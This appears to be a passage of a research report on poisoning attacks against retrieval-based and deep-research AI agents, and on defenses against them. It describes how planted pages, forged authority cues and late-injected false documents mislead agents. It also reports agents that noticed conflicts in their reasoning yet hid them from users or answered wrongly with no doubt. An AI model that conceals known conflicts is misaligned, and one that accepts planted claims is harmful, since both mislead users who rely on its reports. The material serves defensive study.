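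Zhu and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, supplying the documents as local files and leaving web search on. It endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. When the three documents came from low-authority sources, the rate fell to 8%. Source authority made much less difference to the open systems, which had rates of 61.0% for high-authority sources and 46.2% for low-authority ones. The only sign of authority was the documents' own text, which an attacker could fake just as easily.

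### Whether more searching helps

A higher search limit helps if the agent uses the extra searches. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini different search limits and either let it stop early or forced it to use every search. The table shows how often the unreliable page misled the model.

| Design | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, stops when it chooses | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
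| Tool calling, must use every search | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Deep research, stops when it chooses | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research, must use every search | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

Raising the limit did not help the tool-calling agent, because it usually stopped before reaching it. Forcing it to keep searching cut the success rate by half. However, the test favors extra searching because the unreliable page appeared only in the first search, while a real planted page could keep appearing in later ones.

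A false answer can make an agent stop searching sooner. In *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 made an average of 7.1 searches per task without the false document and 4.5 with it, although the system allowed up to 100 steps. It retrieved at least one complete chain of records in 45 of 100 runs without the false document, but in only 16 with it.

The timing of the false evidence also matters. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the failure rate was 40.5% when the false documents entered before research began, 44.2% when they entered partway through and 85.5% when they entered just before the system wrote its report. The agent can still find evidence that outweighs an early falsehood, but it does no more research after one that arrives at the end. A document's rank in the search results made almost no difference, with failure rates between 64% and 67% whether the false documents were at the top, spread through the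 list or at the bottom.

Separate searches don't guarantee independent sources. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open research systems. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages came from sites where anyone can post or edit, mostly Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, the same editable page turned up for two or more questions. An agent that treated each appearance as separate confirmation would count the same source more than once.

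These researchers simulated changes to such pages without altering the live web. When a search returned an altered page, between 38% and 51% of reports repeated its claim, depending on the system. Commercial products differ in how much they rely on these sites, which accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but only 3 of 748 in OpenAI Deep Research's. Blocking the sites barely changed the rated quality of one open system's reports, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. However, Zhang and colleagues caution that such ratings are not very sensitive to which sources a report uses, and blocking also removes genuine first-hand accounts.

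### Whether agents check a direct answer against the records

Agents often fail to check a direct answer even when they can. In the *DRNoise* comparison run, GPT-5.4 switched from the right answer to the false one on 68 tasks. It had retrieved some true records in all 68, but a complete chain in only 10. In two of three closely examined runs, the agent gave the false answer after reading records that refuted it, so too little searching isn't the whole explanation.

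GPT-5.4 answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly when one prompt contained all the records and the false document. Since it could usually do the reasoning when given all the evidence, most failures seem to come from how the agent gathers evidence and when it decides it has enough.

A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 28%. Two versions that specifically told the agent to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised it to 67% and 64%. The researchers wrote those two versions knowing what kind of false document the agent would meet, so the results don't show how well the instructions would work against a different attack.

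When the false claim appeared in an ordinary trade article, it overturned 84.0% of right answers. That share fell to 54.3% when the claim was presented as a hedged, anonymous forum post, and was almost unchanged, at 82.7%, when it was presented as an official audit report.

Models are better at spotting false documents when that is their only task. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all judged to be misleading. Three of those models also powered the research systems in the main experiment, and those systems often endorsed the documents' false conclusions. Checking was easier because the models examined one document at a time and were asked directly whether it was true. When a second agent checked each finished report claim by claim, failure rates fell from 60–76% to 20–58%. That agent searched the same contaminated sources, so it could find the false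 documents again and accept them.

Dong and colleagues found a similar gap. Warning GPT-4.1-mini about unreliable pages had little effect, but using the same model as a separate filter roughly halved the success rate, even though the filter caught only 44.2% of the unreliable pages.

An agent also has to check that a true page answers the right question about the right person, place and date. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the user's. A filter for falsehoods would not remove these documents. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points and by up to 17.3.

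### Whether agents tell the user

Agents rarely tell the user about a conflict, even when they have noticed it. When the agents in Yang and colleagues' study adopted a false search or code result, they warned the user in only 4.2% of final answers. Excluding Muse, which warned far more often than the other agents, the figure was 1.5%.

The models' written reasoning often differed from their final answers. When Qwen3-235B adopted an altered code result, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 96.0% of the time and contained the correct value 64.2% of the time. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted a false search result, 62.8% of the available reasoning summaries mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user. The two GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often. Only the Qwen models exposed their full reasoning, so the rates aren't comparable across developers.

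Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied this directly. They tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the loop and provides the tools. These were Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5 in OpenHands, two sizes of Qwen3.5 in Qwen-Agent, and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. A judge model scored each run on three behaviors:

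- **Identify.** Did the agent recognize a conflict before its final answer?
- **Solve.** After recognizing it, did the agent make a new tool call and then finish properly?
- **Escalate.** If the final answer was wrong, did the agent admit to any uncertainty?

In the controlled tests, each agent received a question with two passages. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 58.4% when both passages supported the right answer to 3.2% when they contradicted each other. The other agents with reported results fell to between 3% and 7%. If one of the two passages was right, picking one at random would do far better, so strict scoring or the choice of questions may explain part of the drop.

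In the other tests, conflicts arose naturally during difficult research tasks. The researchers picked questions on which the model held a confident but wrong belief. When an agent ended with a wrong answer, mentions of the right answer were most common in the first 10% of its steps. The agents had often come across the right answer early but not followed it up.

Agents that recognized a conflict didn't reliably disclose it. Claude Code scored 90.0 out of 100 for identifying conflicts on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, but its wrong answers often expressed no doubt. Escalation also tended to be less common in combinations of agent and benchmark with higher accuracy. The fitted escalation rate fell from about 38% for the least accurate combinations to under 10% for the most accurate. This is only a loose association, because there were fewer than 20 combinations and they involved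 different tasks.

Adding a short instruction to the system prompt to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts made the agents admit uncertainty much more often when they were wrong. On MoNaCo, another set of research questions, the rate rose from 1.6% to 60.7% for GPT-5 and from 13.9% to 60.8% for Claude Code. However, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%.

That may be a good tradeoff. If we treat MoNaCo's partial credit as if answers were simply right or wrong, the share of GPT-5's answers that were wrong and expressed no doubt fell from about 69% to 30%. But the Escalate score covers only wrong answers. If the prompt also made the agent express doubt about most of its right answers, users would learn to ignore the warnings.

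### Cases on the live web

Misleading pages already affect real products. Dong and colleagues describe a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from a scam page on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The code exposed the developer's private key, leading to a loss of about $2,500. The developer ran the code themselves, but an agent with permission to run code could have done so without them.

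Shopping scams are better documented. In *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, Landymore (2026) reports a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about roughly 151 brands. Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included one, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. Smaller brands were the most affected. In June 2026, TechSpot's *PSA* reported similar findings about ChatGPT from the scam-checking service Ask Silver. The scammers may have been trying to deceive shoppers or search engines rather than chatbots, but their sites affect the chatbots' answers in the same way.

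Others have planted claims to test the systems. Landymore describes a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports on researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but posts on other topics mostly did not have this effect. An invented concept is an extreme data void because no other pages exist to contradict the planted ones.

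These cases don't show how often a planted page would outweigh honest pages on the live web. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of research agents' security and found none that had tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial product. Researchers have good reason to avoid publishing falsehoods where real users might find them. But after Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov released a draft of their paper on editable pages, moderators of online forums about medical supplements reported that people were already posting misleading content to influence AI answers.

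## How should a tool-using agent settle a conflict?

An agent should use a rule that depends on something an attacker is unlikely to control. The table shows what the attacker must not control under each of the main rules.

| Rule | What the attacker must not control | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Count the documents | Half or more of the independent documents that answer the question | The planted answer can win the vote |
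| Let the more credible document prevail | The credibility scores | One planted document with a forged top score defeats all the honest ones |
| Keep the closed-book answer unless enough documents oppose it | The model's memory, or a third or more of the documents | The attacker can force a wrong answer or block a correction |
| Accept the latest source | The latest source | One planted document decides the answer |

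Two of these rules can also fail without an attacker, if the closed-book answer is out of date or the documents all repeat the same mistake.

The best choice depends on where the documents come from. If only a few verified employees can edit a company's database, an attacker would struggle to plant half of the relevant documents, so counting how many documents support each answer is reasonable. On the open web, one person can publish any number of pages, so relying on a list of publishers whose identity the system checks is safer than counting. Accepting the latest source makes sense for a single trusted record, such as an official staff directory, where new entries replace old ones.

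### A procedure, applied to case 4

The procedure below combines several of these ideas, but no experiment has tested it as a whole. Case 4 of the ten-document example shows how it works. The model's closed-book answer is A, with a confidence of 0.8, but six honest documents correctly name B and four planted ones name A. Case 3 has the same evidence, but the correct answer is A.

1. **Decide from the task which source should win.** The user wants to know who heads the agency now, so the agent needs the true answer. If the user had asked what a particular page says, the agent could simply report it.
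2. **Record the closed-book answer before reading anything.** The agent stores A and 0.8, and notes that this kind of fact can change.
3. **Group documents that share an origin.** The agent finds no sign that any of the ten do, so the count stays at six to four.
4. **Treat retrieved text as evidence, never as instructions.** If a page naming A also tells AI systems to ignore other sources, the agent disregards the command and counts the page once.
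5. **Apply the rule that fits the attacker.** The agent allows for three planted documents and gives its memory no vote, because the post may have changed hands. It accepts an answer only if that answer would still lead after losing three documents. B would trail by three to four and A by one to six, so neither qualifies.
6. **If the margin is thin, seek evidence through a channel the attacker is unlikely to control.** The agent opens the government's record of appointments at an address its developer supplied. The record shows that B took office after the model's training cutoff.
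7. **If the conflict remains, report it or abstain.** Here the agent can answer B and mention that some pages still name A.

In case 3, the first five steps would give the same result, but the record would show A still in office. The agent can therefore distinguish two cases that can't be told apart using only memory and document counts. It would still get the answer wrong if the attacker could edit the record, or if the government were slow to update it.

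Suppose the record is right 95% of the time, allowing for both mistakes and tampering. If it names B, it multiplies the odds for B by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Under one of the earlier assumptions about the attacker, the ten documents gave B a probability of 58%, which the record raises to 96%. If the attacker is just as likely to plant six documents as four, the record raises B from 20% to 83%. B is now the better answer in both cases, but the agent is much less certain in the second.

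### How well the evidence supports the steps

In experiments on task wording, models often used a source that the task had ruled out, which shows why step 1 matters. But the researchers told the models which source to use, so they didn't test whether an agent can work this out from an ordinary request.

Recording the closed-book answer has more direct support. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense in which the model, Llama-3.1-8B, writes down what it knows separately from the documents. With five planted documents per question, removing this step lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 77% to 68% and raised the attack success rate from 5% to 14%. The model could answer 81% of these questions from memory. The benefit would probably be smaller for facts that have changed since training.

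Grouping documents by similarity, as TrustRAG does, worked well against planted texts that resembled one another but less well against more varied ones. When Wei and colleagues combined documents from three kinds of attack, the attacks on TrustRAG succeeded 13% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 2% to 3% when all the documents came from one kind. An agent could instead group pages by publisher or by the source they cite, but these tests don't show how well that would work. The agent also shouldn't always count a group as one vote, because two reports from the same source can contain some independent evidence.

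Dong and colleagues' tests are encouraging for step 4, since research agents resisted most planted instructions. But false claims misled the agents far more often than these instructions did, so step 4 leaves most of the problem unsolved.

Mathematical proofs support the individual rules in step 5, but the agent still has to guess how many documents an attacker could plant. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) assumes that planted documents are a minority. It checks documents when they enter the database, when the system retrieves them and when the model answers. On 100 questions, this cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%, but the attacker didn't adapt to the defense.

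In the experiment that supports step 7, agents reported unresolved conflicts much more often when a short instruction told them to, although GPT-5 lost some accuracy.

### Does a second search help?

The answer in case 4 depends on step 6, which has little direct support. ShieldRAG provides some related evidence because it searches twice, but both searches use the same document collection. It works as follows:

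1. Retrieve five documents and drop any that share too few words with the question, or suspiciously many.
2. Have the model answer from each remaining document alone.
3. Rewrite the question around each of these candidate answers and search again, leaving out the documents already used.
4. Have the model remove irrelevant, conflicting and unsupported claims from the new documents.
5. Answer from what remains, together with the model's separately recorded knowledge.

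The final prompt doesn't include the candidate answers, because adding them made attacks more successful.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with five planted documents per question, drawn from three kinds of attack. Each pair gives accuracy, then attack success rate, over 100 questions per dataset.

| Dataset | Closed-book accuracy | No defense | TrustRAG | ShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
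| Natural Questions | 81% | 30%, 64% | 68%, 13% | 77%, 5% |
| MS-MARCO | 82% | 36%, 66% | 75%, 14% | 80%, 10% |
| HotpotQA | 56% | 10%, 88% | 45%, 21% | 57%, 14% |

ShieldRAG was more accurate than the other defenses on all three datasets, but under this heavy attack it did about as well as a model answering without the documents. It beat that model when nothing had been planted, with accuracy of 87%, 90% and 63%. The model could already answer most of the questions in two of the three datasets from memory, so these results are weak evidence about case 4, where its memory is out of date.

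ShieldRAG's accuracy on Natural Questions depended on how it searched. When Wei and colleagues replaced the separate searches with one search based on a single answer, accuracy fell from 77% to 60%. When they let the second search return documents already used, it fell to 64%.

But the second search still returned at least one planted document on 58% of questions. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that excluding documents already used can't guarantee that the new evidence is independent or harmless. The attacker in their test also had only five documents per question, so each one ShieldRAG used in the first round left fewer for the second. An attacker with 20 documents would still have many left for the second round.

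They also tested an attacker who knew the word-overlap filter and rewrote documents to pass it. With up to ten rewrites per question, the attack success rate on HotpotQA rose from 20% to 27%. They didn't test one who planted documents specifically for the second round of searches.

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes another defense that also retrieves more documents than usual. But retrieving more documents from the same collection may not lower the share that are planted, so an agent that can reach an official register, or a database with restricted editing, should check it before running another general search.

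### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by where they come from. The spec's own fixed rules come first, then instructions from system messages, developers and users, in that order. Tool results and quoted text have no authority, so the model should ignore any instructions in them unless someone with authority has told it to follow them, as when a user asks it to carry out the steps in a manual.

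OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged. The new version lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk. It also lets users explicitly override the rule on controlling an action's side effects, which they couldn't do before.

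The ranking determines only whose instructions a model should follow, so a model could obey it perfectly and still accept a planted factual claim.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec covers how models should use context, including tool results. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the model should weigh the value of this information against risks, such as its being out of date. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should state its assumption or ask the user. In one example, an agent that pays bills automatically asks before paying if the bank details have changed. This precaution is sensible because an attacker trying to steal a payment would change those details. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

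Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) relies mostly on the model's judgment, describing factors and priorities for it to weigh, but also sets some absolute limits. With either company's models, a developer who wants a guaranteed check before every payment should build it into the surrounding software so that it doesn't depend on the model.

### When the agent is sure enough to act

An agent needs to be more certain before it pays a bill than before it answers a question, because a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse. Suppose a right action gains G, a wrong one loses L, and doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability of being right, the agent should act only if:

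p × G > (1 − p) × L

This is the same as:

p > L / (L + G)

If the loss and the gain are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If L is 9 and G is 1, it is 0.9.

Suppose the user in case 4 wants the agent to email a confidential file to the agency's head, and that sending it to the right person gains 1 while sending it to the wrong person loses 9. If the appointments record has raised the probability that B heads the agency to 83%, the agent can reasonably tell the user that B probably does. But it shouldn't send B the file, because the expected result is 0.83 × 1 − 0.17 × 9, or about −0.7. At 96%, the expected result is about +0.6, so the agent should send it.

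The agent can often reduce the loss from a mistake instead of becoming more certain. It could save the email as a draft and ask the user to check the recipient. If that cut the loss to 1, the threshold would fall to 0.5.

Tasks with several steps need more certainty about each fact. If an action depends on three independent facts, each 96% certain, the probability that all three are right is only 88%, which is below the 0.9 threshold.

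The formula is only as accurate as its estimate of p, so a developer should test how often the model is right on similar questions before using its stated confidence as p.

### Cost, delay and too many abstentions

The most obvious objection to this procedure is the extra computation and time it takes. ShieldRAG, which is similar in scale, averaged nine model calls per question and took 4.6 to 4.9 times as long as standard RAG. That was about two seconds per question, but a large model or a slow website could make it much longer.

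Most questions don't need every step. For most questions in Han and colleagues' fact-checking tests, for example, no passage met their method's criteria for exclusion. If one question in five needed the full procedure and took five times as long, the average time would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 times the original, plus the time needed to detect conflicts.

However, an attacker can exploit an agent that skips steps. If planted documents fill the search results and agree with the model's outdated memory, the agent detects no conflict. It should therefore check an independent source before any high-stakes action, even when all its evidence agrees.

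The delay can also do harm of its own. If waiting costs D, the agent should act when:

p > (L − D) / (L + G)

With L = 9, G = 1 and D = 1, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8, so an agent that is 83% sure of B should send the file. D should come from the user's task and never from a retrieved page, because an attacker could invent a deadline to rush the agent.

The same stakes can be used to calculate the value of a check. An agent that acts on whichever name the appointments record gives will be right 95% of the time, for an average result of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. If the agent would otherwise do nothing, the check is worthwhile as long as making it lowers that average by less than 0.5.

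Abstentions are harder to defend because an attacker can cause them by planting documents, and four are enough to block the right answer in step 5. An independent source can still settle the question, but not every question has one.

When there is no such source, the agent should usually report both answers and where each came from, which is more useful than refusing. If a wrong answer would do no more harm than a right one would do good, the agent can also say which answer is more likely, even if that answer has only a 58% chance of being right. It should decline to answer altogether only when a wrong answer would do serious harm. Developers should measure how often it declines ordinary questions that involve no attack.
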